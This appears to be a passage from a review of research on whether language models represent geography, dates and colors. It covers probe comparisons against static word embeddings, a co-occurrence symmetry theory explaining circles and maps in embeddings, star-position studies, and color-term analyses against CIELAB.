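*World Properties without World Models*, by the psychologist Elan Barenholtz, compares static embeddings with language models directly. An earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), found small language models no better than Word2Vec, a widely used set of static embeddings. Llama-2 scored much higher, but on different and far larger lists of names.

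Earlier versions of the paper used small sets of well-known cities, and one with 100 cities reported R² values of up to 0.87. A fifth of the cities were set aside for testing, so that score was computed on only about 20 cities. The latest version drops an analysis of 272 cities and uses the lists of places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released.

Barenholtz used static embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Salt Lake City" becomes the average of the vectors for "salt", "lake" and "city", with nothing to indicate that the words form a name. He then trained the same kind of ridge regression on the same training names and scored it on the same test names.

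The averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.881 and 0.785, so this crude baseline reaches more than half of its score on both.

Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to the names of places farther east, west, north or south, to find out what information a probe could use. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", presumably because most countries that use them lie east of the Americas. Western places were closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue", and southern ones to "dengue" and "Madagascar". None of these words gives a position, but their similarity to place names had correlations of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude. Country names mattered most among the categories he tested. Removing the subspace they span from GloVe lowered the R² for latitude by about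 0.10 from 0.47, three times as much as removing the subspace spanned by comparable random words. The probe therefore doesn't depend on associations with country names alone.

Llama-2 starts from a similar level. It also assigns each token a fixed vector before its first layer, and the average of these vectors over a place name's tokens predicts latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60. The rest of the model's score depends on how its layers process the name.

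### When each entity has its own vector

Averaging word vectors can't resolve ambiguous names. A static vector for "Georgia" mixes the American state with the country in the Caucasus. Wikipedia2Vec, a set of embeddings trained on Wikipedia, avoids this by learning a separate vector for each article's subject as well as for each word. These entity vectors are still static, so looking one up involves no sentence and no layers.

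Barenholtz compared them with the other representations on the test names that have an entity vector, which are 5,984 places and 4,707 figures:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
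| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is too small to be statistically reliable for year of death, but Llama-2-7B is clearly better on places. Its median error there is about the distance from London to Zurich, compared with about the distance from London to Istanbul for the entity vectors.

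Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia must therefore place most names fairly well and some very badly, while the entity vectors place nearly all of them only roughly.

### What knowing the country is worth

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that country labels alone could produce a map. Barenholtz measured how good that map would be, using a predictor that is given each place's true country and outputs the average position of that country's places in the training data. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model's score.

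A small example shows why this number is so high. It has two test cities in each of three countries, and the training places in those countries have average latitudes of 62, 42 and 7 (the averages and predictions are invented, and the true latitudes rounded):

| City | True latitude | Country average | Order reversed | Order right, countries misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, Finland | 60 | 62 | 63 | 50 |
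| Kokkola, Finland | 64 | 62 | 61 | 54 |
| Lecce, Italy | 40 | 42 | 43 | 50 |
| Genoa, Italy | 44 | 42 | 41 | 54 |
| Port Harcourt, Nigeria | 5 | 7 | 8 | −5 |
| Abuja, Nigeria | 9 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The six true latitudes average 37, and predicting 37 for every city gives squared errors that add up to 3,124. Predicting the country average is off by 2 degrees for every city, so the squared errors add up to 24 and R² is 1 − 24/3,124, or 0.99. A predictor that reverses the order of the cities in every country and is off by 3 degrees for each city still scores 1 − 54/3,124, or 0.98. The predictions in the last column have the right order and spacing inside each country but put each country 10 degrees too far north or south, so their R² is only 0.81.

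The within-group correlation, which measures what R² misses here, is the correlation between the true values and the predictions after each country's average is subtracted from both. The true latitudes of Helsinki and Kokkola become −2 and 2. The reversed predictions become 1 and −1, and the same happens in Italy and Nigeria, so the correlation is −1. For the last column, the correlation is 1. Predictions that equal the country averages all become zero, so their correlation is undefined.

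On the real places, the within-country correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe, which captured almost no order within countries. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for places in the same country. This removed all order within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences between the probe's predictions within a country had made them less accurate overall.

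Within continents, Llama-2 seems to do much better than GloVe, with a latitude correlation of 0.80 against 0.33. But the predictor that uses only the country reaches 0.92, so most of Llama-2's correlation could come from identifying the country.

For historical figures, the century accounts for nearly all the variance in death year. The death years in the list have a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, while dates spread evenly over a century have one of about 29, so predicting the average year for each century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true dates at only 0.12, and GloVe's at 0.05.

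Latitude and year of death, unlike the force in the orbit experiments, are therefore easy to predict through a shortcut when the items come from the whole world or span three millennia. Knowing only each item's country or century is enough for a nearly perfect score.

The activations could still contain substantial geography below the level of countries, despite the low correlations. A probe trained on the whole world is fitted to minimize total error, and about 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so a better fit within countries hardly improves its score. Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for the United States had an R² of 0.799 with the same 7B model, though state labels could explain much of that, as country labels can for the world.

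### Subtracting word statistics and countries from the activations

If a language model's map consists largely of word statistics, removing those statistics from the activations should destroy most of it. To test this, Barenholtz fitted a linear function that predicts the activations from static embeddings, subtracted its predictions and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed at most a third of the activations' variance but most of the probe's performance. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, depending on the static embeddings used, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death.

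In one control, he removed the same share of variance along random directions. In another, he repeated the subtraction with static vectors assigned to the wrong names. Neither had much effect on the probe, so the loss comes specifically from removing the information that each name's static vector shares with its activation.

That shared information could be just the country each place is in. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything a linear map could predict from each place's country label. A new probe on the remainder had an R² of 0.01 or less, so nearly all of the original score depended on country identity.

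Some order within countries survived. The new probe's within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the 0.35 and 0.23 from the full activations. They probably rose because the probe was trained with the differences between countries removed, which left only the differences within countries to fit. The tiny R² is consistent with a correlation of 0.55, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, and the correlation accounts for roughly 30% of that, or about 1% of the total.

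Finally, he removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after he removed an equal amount of variance at random. So static embeddings share part of the order within countries, but Llama-2's activations also contain order that neither country labels nor a linear map from those embeddings explains. This remaining order is the study's best evidence for something more map-like, though it could also consist of labels for smaller regions, such as states and provinces, which the analysis didn't remove. For dates, the within-century correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03, leaving almost nothing.

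### Leaving out a continent or a period

Gurnee and Tegmark's test on missing countries kept each country's neighbors in the training data. Barenholtz ran a harder group holdout by leaving out one of five continents at a time. For the historical figures he left out one of five periods, each with about the same number of people. These are the R² values over all the left-out groups together, next to those from a random split of the same names:

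| Representation | Coordinates, random split | Coordinates, continent left out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

With a continent left out, every representation did worse than always answering with the average position, including the entity vectors, which scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, the median error in longitude was more than 140 degrees for all four representations in the table, about the difference in longitude between Chicago and Iran.

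This test is harsh because hardly any training places outside the Americas lie west of Iceland, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data. If a model represented longitude as a circle, which Feuerstein and colleagues consider possible, a probe fitted to a straight line could fail even if the model's map were intact. But this can't explain the failure on latitude, which doesn't wrap around.

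The held-out periods show more clearly when a probe generalizes. Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, close to its 101 years under a random split, but rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. GloVe followed the same pattern, with errors of 156 to 183 years in the middle periods, against 174 under a random split. Probes on averaged word vectors can therefore also generalize to a held-out period when they have training data from the periods on both sides, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did, so passing that test isn't evidence of a timeline that only a language model has.

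### Crediting the language model fairly

In Barenholtz's tests, Llama-2-7B's R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's across coordinates and dates, and about 0.11 higher than the entity vectors' on coordinates. The confidence intervals for these differences exclude zero. Llama-2-7B also orders places within countries better than any static embedding he tested. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack an internal map.

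The entity vectors have advantages too. Each one belongs to a known subject, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which Georgia is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Barenholtz treats them as an existence proof that, once the subject is known, fixed word associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance. They don't show that a language model gets its answer in the same way.

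Another limitation is that he tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B. Much larger models now exist and may represent more than countries and centuries, although Gurnee and Tegmark's test on missing countries showed little gain from size. The baseline, however, probably understates what word associations can provide, because averaging ignores the order of the words in a name.

Barenholtz proposes that any study that decodes a property from a language model should also run static embeddings on the same items, which takes little compute and requires no access to the model. The study should then report how large the model's advantage is and whether the model only distinguishes items more finely than word associations do or has a different kind of structure. Telling these apart would require holding out whole groups of items or using items for which word associations and the facts imply different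 answers. For example, a story could describe a town called Santa Rosa on the coast of Norway. Word associations with the name would shift a probe's prediction toward Spanish-speaking America, while a representation of the described location would put the town in Scandinavia.

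## Why text statistics produce circles, lines and maps

Static word embeddings reach more than half of Llama-2-7B's probe scores on places and dates, but Barenholtz's comparison doesn't explain why counting neighboring words should produce a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their explanation covers maps, timelines, and the circles that earlier studies found in language models' activations for months and days of the week.

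### From word counts to coordinates

The theory starts from how often two words occur near each other, compared with chance. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together (within 16 words of each other in the experiments), and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be how common each word is on its own. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence is

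M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This quantity is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often. It always lies between −2 and 2, and it is usually close to log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), a standard measure of word association.

The values of M* for all pairs of words make up a large table, or matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list with one number per word, such that multiplying the matrix by the list returns a multiple of the same list. The multiplier is the eigenvalue. In earlier work, Karkada and others had shown that Word2Vec and similar methods approximately learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If φ is one of these eigenvectors and λ its eigenvalue, the embedding of word i has a coordinate of

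φ(i) · √|λ|

A small example shows how this can produce a shape. Here are invented values of M* for the names of the seasons:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

To multiply the matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0), one multiplies each row's entries by the corresponding numbers in the list and adds the products. The spring row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the autumn row gives −0.8, and the summer and winter rows give 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

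Scaling both lists to length 1 and multiplying them by √0.8 gives the coordinates. Spring lies at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) is also an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.4. It adds a third, smaller coordinate, 0.32 for spring and autumn and −0.32 for summer and winter. The last eigenvector gives all four seasons the same number, so it doesn't affect the shape.

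The circle appears because each entry in the table depends only on how far apart two seasons are, a property called translation symmetry. When evenly spaced items on a closed cycle have this symmetry, the table's eigenvectors are always waves, and the numbers in the table determine only how large each wave is.

### The months, wave by wave

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that the months come close to this symmetry. January and February co-occur about as often as November and December, and co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the symmetry in a smaller sample of Wikipedia. After filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb, they found that the interval between two months alone accounted for 87%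 of the variance in their co-occurrence.

To derive the shape, Karkada and colleagues place the months on a line from −1 to 1 whose ends join, so that a year has length 2. They assume that co-occurrence at a distance Δx is proportional to e^(−|Δx|/σ), where σ sets how quickly it declines. They also add up the repetitions of the calendar, since a mention of January near April can mean the January before or after. The embedding then consists of pairs of cosine and sine waves, cos(kₙx) and sin(kₙx), with

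kₙ = πn and amplitude aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²))

This amplitude formula is exact in the limit of very many evenly spaced points. With σ = 0.5, co-occurrence falls to about 37% of its value every three months, leaving aside the repetitions, and the waves are as follows:

| n | Cycles per year | Amplitude | What the wave adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | Puts the months on a circle in calendar order |
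| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | Moves January and July one way and April and October the other, which bends the circle into a saddle |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21 | Adds a finer ripple with three peaks a year |

The exact formula for twelve points gives 0.55 and 0.32 for the first two amplitudes, so the limit is a good approximation. A plot of the two largest components shows only the yearly wave, so the months appear as a circle. In three dimensions, they form a saddle shape, like a Pringle.

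The circle stands out because co-occurrence declines gradually as months get further apart. If two months co-occurred more than chance only when they were a few days apart (a very small σ), all the waves would have nearly the same amplitude and none would dominate.

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with their Wikipedia embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The plots look very similar, although the theory correctly predicts only the relative sizes of the waves, not their absolute scale. For the embeddings, Storan and colleagues found that the predicted and actual positions of a month had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names.

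### Years, places and what a probe reads

A timeline has two ends that don't join, so its waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together these two waves make an open loop, and faster waves add ripples to it. The embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow this pattern.

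Places are harder to analyze because they aren't evenly spaced, so no simple formula gives the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues calculated them numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The leading patterns varied slowly across the country, much like those in word embeddings and Gemma. But they chose by eye how fast co-occurrence falls with distance, and they left out Gemma's largest component because it reflected whether a state's name has two tokens, as "New York" does.

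All of this concerns a single country, so it doesn't show whether co-occurrence declines smoothly across national borders or drops sharply at them. A sharp drop would break the symmetry and produce something closer to the country labels that accounted for nearly all of the probe's score in Barenholtz's study.

If years and places are stored as waves, it may seem odd that a linear probe can recover an ordinary date or latitude. But adding up enough sine waves gives a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1,

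x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A probe only has to find the weights. In the idealized periodic case, the slowest sine wave gives an R² of 0.61, the two slowest give 0.76 and the three slowest give 0.83. More generally, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of principal components the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions of the concept. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

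They tested this on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to the Wikipedia embeddings of a random half of the years. The error on the training years fell as predicted. The error on the held-out years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training examples, a familiar effect of overfitting. Adding a ridge penalty removed this peak.

This may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's smaller probes recovered the order of places and dates before they recovered the actual values. A slow wave puts most years in order but is curved, and faster waves have to be added to straighten it.

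The theory also suggests why Barenholtz's probes could place a period left out of training when it had neighbors on both sides, but did badly when it was the earliest or latest period. In an embedding of this kind, each year mainly resembles the years close to it, so a ridge probe predicts a missing year from the nearest years in its training data. For years outside the training range, its predictions drift back toward the average. Such an embedding contains a complete timeline by construction, so a probe's failure to extrapolate is not good evidence that a representation lacks one.

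### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the month circle depends on its obvious source, text that mentions two months together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the 25,000-word co-occurrence matrix. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts, and left the other entries unchanged. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

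The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out when choosing the plane for the plot, because its other meaning distorts its position.) The similarities between the new embeddings also closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had removed.

Two months get similar embeddings if they tend to appear near the same words, even if the months never appear together. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

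The embedding has 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the edited matrix. A pattern that hundreds of words share is stronger than a gap in the entries for twelve words. With as many dimensions as words, the embedding could reproduce the matrix in full, including the zeros.

Karkada and colleagues make this precise with a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the text itself but influences which words do. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

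P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at 0 and falls off on both sides. They assume that the time of year is the only thing connecting two words. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the seasons of the two words overlap. Co-occurrence therefore depends only on the interval between their peaks. In this version, the symmetry is a consequence of the model, and the researchers don't have to assume it.

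The model also explains why the deletion has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always changes the same 144 entries (12 × 12). With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

This strengthens Marcus's objection to Gurnee and Tegmark, because a system could learn from the rivers, dishes and sports teams mentioned near both Dallas and Austin that the two cities are close, even if no sentence names them together. It also weakens the idea that the geometry only records which names appear together, because the shared variable behind the statistics is the actual season.

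### Chords and the night sky

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. They consider any set of transformations, such as shifts, reflections or rotations, that leaves the co-occurrences unchanged. The set determines which patterns can appear in the embedding, just as symmetry under calendar shifts leads to waves, and the text determines how large each pattern is.

Their musical example shows how much these patterns can differ from the coordinates people would choose. They counted which major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing the music or exchanging major and minor by inversion barely changes the counts, and treating all pairs related by these operations as equal preserves 82% of the variance. The theory then predicts the chords' positions in the leading plane of the embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The major chords in this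 plane follow the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on). C and C-sharp are next to each other on a piano but almost opposite on this circle. A researcher who scored the embedding against the order of the piano keys might conclude that it had no clear structure.

The night sky provides a test of language-model representations. Astronomers give a star's position by its right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and recorded activations from seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere from the top eight principal components of the activations,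 using a linear regression trained on the other objects.

In six of the seven models, the best layers gave an R² of roughly 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the probe usually found about the right part of the sky. The distances between activations showed no sign of a flat chart, in which right ascension would jump from 360 degrees back to 0. The representation of the sky therefore wraps around, but it remains uncertain whether the representation of longitude on Earth does too. There was also no consistent trace of how far away the stars are, so the models represent the sky as seen from Earth and not the stars' arrangement in space.

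Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the same activations. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on the sphere. The five of degree 2 vary more quickly, and one, for example, separates both poles from the equator. The seven of degree 3 vary more quickly still. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had fitted only x, y and z, so they could not have found the higher degrees.

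In five of the seven models, the principal components followed the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mostly of degree 1 and the next four of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Degree 1 spreads over four components instead of three because the model also strongly separates stars from constellations. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no clear order.

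Describing the representation as spherical harmonics is close to describing it as a sphere, although Storan and colleagues present the first description as a correction of the second. The degree-1 part is a sphere, and the higher degrees bend it, as the faster waves bend the circle of months into a saddle. The theory also leaves much unexplained. The angle between two objects accounts for about half of the variance in the similarity of their activations in Mistral Large 2, but only 7% in gpt-oss-120b.

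### Where the sphere comes from

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky in their general Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Many star names, such as "peacock" and "mimosa", have other meanings there. They then examined 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was statistically significant. Embeddings from those four books, which total 131,000 words, matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the degree-1 part of Mistral Large 2. In simulations, matching Mistral's score took about 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

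The match is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the books for agreeing with the sky. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one of the 24 books should pass by chance. Four passed, which is more than chance would explain. But the result shows only that the word statistics of some star guides contain the sphere, not that language models learned it from them.

The models might also calculate the rough sphere from memorized coordinates. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates and let the models reason first, the models placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree of their true positions. Even gpt-oss-120b, whose sphere was hard to decode, did so for over 70% of them. Star guides that mention neighboring objects together could hardly provide that precision, so the models have probably memorized coordinates from catalogs. The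 sphere might still be unrelated to those coordinates.

The prompts could also have produced some of the structure. They end where the model has to name a nearby object, so two stars in the same part of the sky have many of the same likely answers. With general prompts such as "X was named after", the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. To separate these explanations, one could invent a star, state its coordinates in the prompt and ask what lies near it. The invented name would never have co-occurred with other names in the training text, so finding the star's representation in the right place would indicate that the model had calculated the position.

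### A law about text

The theory gives a benchmark an expected form for the representation, which an atlas cannot provide. Latitude and right ascension are human conventions, and a model can encode the same information as waves or harmonics. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the cosine similarity between two representations reflects the shortest path between them along the curve or surface on which they lie. Scoring only the straight-line fit to human coordinates could therefore miss a faithful representation.

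This theory describes text rather than the world, so one could conclude that the models have learned nothing beyond text statistics. In support of that reading, the circle, the timeline and the map all appear in embeddings that use only counts of word pairs. The embeddings also reproduce distortions in those counts. For example, years pass at a constant rate, but the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

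The proofs, however, cover only word embeddings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar argument for models that predict the next token, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. Language models also use context in ways that pair counts do not capture. When the prompt is just "May", Gemma's activation lies off the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves toward the circle through successive layers. Gemma's representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also similar, even though the years are a century apart, because the model takes in each digit as a separate token.

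On the other reading, text statistics reflect the structure of the world, so learning them is a way of learning about the world. The seasonal words support this, since people write about skiing in winter because that is when they ski. But whether the statistics reflect that structure depends on the text. Star guides follow the layout of the sky because they direct readers from one object to the next, while general text containing the same names does not follow it.

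These readings are compatible, since one concerns what a model learned from and the other concerns why that source is informative. They lead to different predictions only where the text doesn't match the world. Researchers could, for example, rewrite a corpus so that "ski" and "snow" appeared near "July" as often as they now do near "January", but keep every sentence stating that July follows June. Co-occurrence theory predicts that the embedding of "July" would move toward the winter months. A language model trained on that corpus might still place July between June and August, which would be evidence that it had learned the order from what the sentences state. Karkada and colleagues edited the statistics only for word embeddings, so this experiment on a language model remains to be done.

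## Comparing color terms with human color space

Unlike a city's latitude, the similarity of two colors depends on the observer. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet most people find them more alike than either is to green. The ground truth for color similarity therefore can't come from physics alone, so researchers rely on summaries of what people see.

### A space fitted to human judgments

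The usual summary of human color space is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. It gives every color three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for its position between green and red, and b* for its position between blue and yellow. The angle around the gray axis is the hue, and the distance from that axis, √(a*² + b*²), is the chroma, or vividness.

*Advances in Structural Colors* explains that in the Commission's earlier diagram, from 1931, two colors the same distance apart could look very different in one region and almost identical in another. CIELAB reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. *Can qualia be geometric?* calls CIELAB approximately uniform and notes that the available colors depend on the lighting, the reference white and the viewing conditions.

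The original measure of color difference was the straight-line distance between two points in the color space. Later formulas weight lightness, chroma and hue differently in different parts of the space. *Optimizing Correction Factors on Color Differences for Automotive Painting Services* lists six formulas, two of them named after the carmaker Audi, without claiming that the list is complete. Studies of language models have mostly used CMC or CIEDE2000.

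All these formulas have trouble with large differences. *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* (2022) found that people perceive a large difference as less than the sum of the small differences between the same two colors. Stark, Turton and Bujack, in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), tested whether this effect is equally strong throughout color space. They showed 755 people sets of three colors and asked which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. The colors lay on a line from green to pink or one from blue to orange. The effect appeared on both lines but differed in strength.

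Large distances shrink by different amounts in different parts of color space, so even their order is uncertain, and a comparison that uses only order is still affected. *Categorical colour geometry* (2019) makes the related point that the structure color space inherits from the mixing of lights lets one compare the sizes of parallel color differences, but not of differences in arbitrary directions. Determining whether red differs from green more than blue differs from yellow therefore requires further evidence from human judgments.

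### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) depends on exactly such comparisons. It computes the distance between every pair of items in each of two spaces, then correlates the two tables. Here are the distances for the pure red, green and blue of a computer screen, next to invented distances between a model's vectors for the three words:

| Pair | Original CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 | Model (invented) |
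|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 171 | 87 | 0.5 |
| Red and blue | 176 | 53 | 0.2 |
| Green and blue | 259 | 83 | 0.4 |

A common way to correlate the tables is Kendall's τ, the measure of order that Feuerstein and colleagues used for places. Three distances give three pairs to compare. The model's distances have the same order as those from CIEDE2000, so τ is 1. The model agrees with the original formula on only one comparison (red and blue are closer together than green and blue) and disagrees on two, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Changing the formula therefore turns a perfect score into a negative one, even with the same model and color space. With more colors, such reversals affect the score less, but they still occur.

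RSA involves no training, so it can't create a structure that the model lacks. But it compares whole vectors, and a word's vector also reflects how common the word is, its grammar and its other meanings. A trained linear map can pick out the few directions that carry color, stretch them as needed and ignore the rest. With few color terms, though, this flexibility could let the map create a color structure that the model lacks.

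*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compared 20 colors without such a regression, because it distorts distances and easily overfits. The paper instead rotated, shifted, uniformly scaled and flipped one space to line it up with the other, which leaves the relative distances unchanged.

### Eighteen color words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was the founding study of color in language models. It used an earlier survey in which 51 speakers of American English each gave one-word names to 330 Munsell chips (standardized color samples). The speakers used 122 names, and the researchers analyzed the 18 most common, including "red", "green", "maroon" and "lavender". They placed each name in CIELAB at the average position of the chips given that name.

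The researchers took vectors for the same names from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The names appeared in random sentences from the web in one condition and in templates such as "the skirt is red" in another, with the same objects for every color. For comparison, they also used fastText embeddings and simple co-occurrence statistics.

They scored each representation by RSA and by a linear map from vectors to CIELAB. For the map they reported Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, with a control task that shuffled the colors among the chips:

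| Representation | RSA, best layer | RSA, average layer | Selectivity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| BERT, templates | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, templates | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | (one vector) | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | (one vector) | 0.71 |

The correspondence with human color space is real, since the RSA correlations lost significance when the researchers shuffled the colors, but it is modest. A τ of 0.24 means about 62% of the comparisons were in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

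These scores give little support to Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that large-scale pretraining captures the color space "markedly better" than simple models do. BERT's score is the best of more than twenty layers, while fastText has only one vector per word, and BERT's average score across layers is lower than fastText's. The highest RSA in the study, 0.33, came from RoBERTa when it was given isolated color words, but its average across layers in that condition was close to zero. With only 18 words, picking the best layer can easily produce differences of this size.

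Another weakness of the linear map is that its input included color information from the survey rather than the model. The input for each chip was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given that chip. If 40 speakers called a chip "green" and 11 called it "aqua", the input was 40 parts of the "green" vector and 11 parts of the "aqua" vector. A linear map can recover these proportions from any set of vectors, as long as none is a linear combination of the others, and the proportions alone provide a lot of information about the chip's color.

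Random vectors for the 18 names should therefore score nearly as well as BERT's. The shuffled control can't detect this, because it also breaks the connection between the names and the colors. This would explain why every representation, including raw co-occurrence statistics, had a selectivity between 0.70 and 0.78. RSA doesn't have this problem, since it uses one vector per name and the survey supplies only the CIELAB positions.

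The models' representations of warm colors such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than those of cool colors such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a 2017 finding by Gibson and others that people across languages communicate warm colors more efficiently, perhaps because objects that matter to people tend to be warm-colored and backgrounds cool-colored. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias enters the text and that the models learn it from there.

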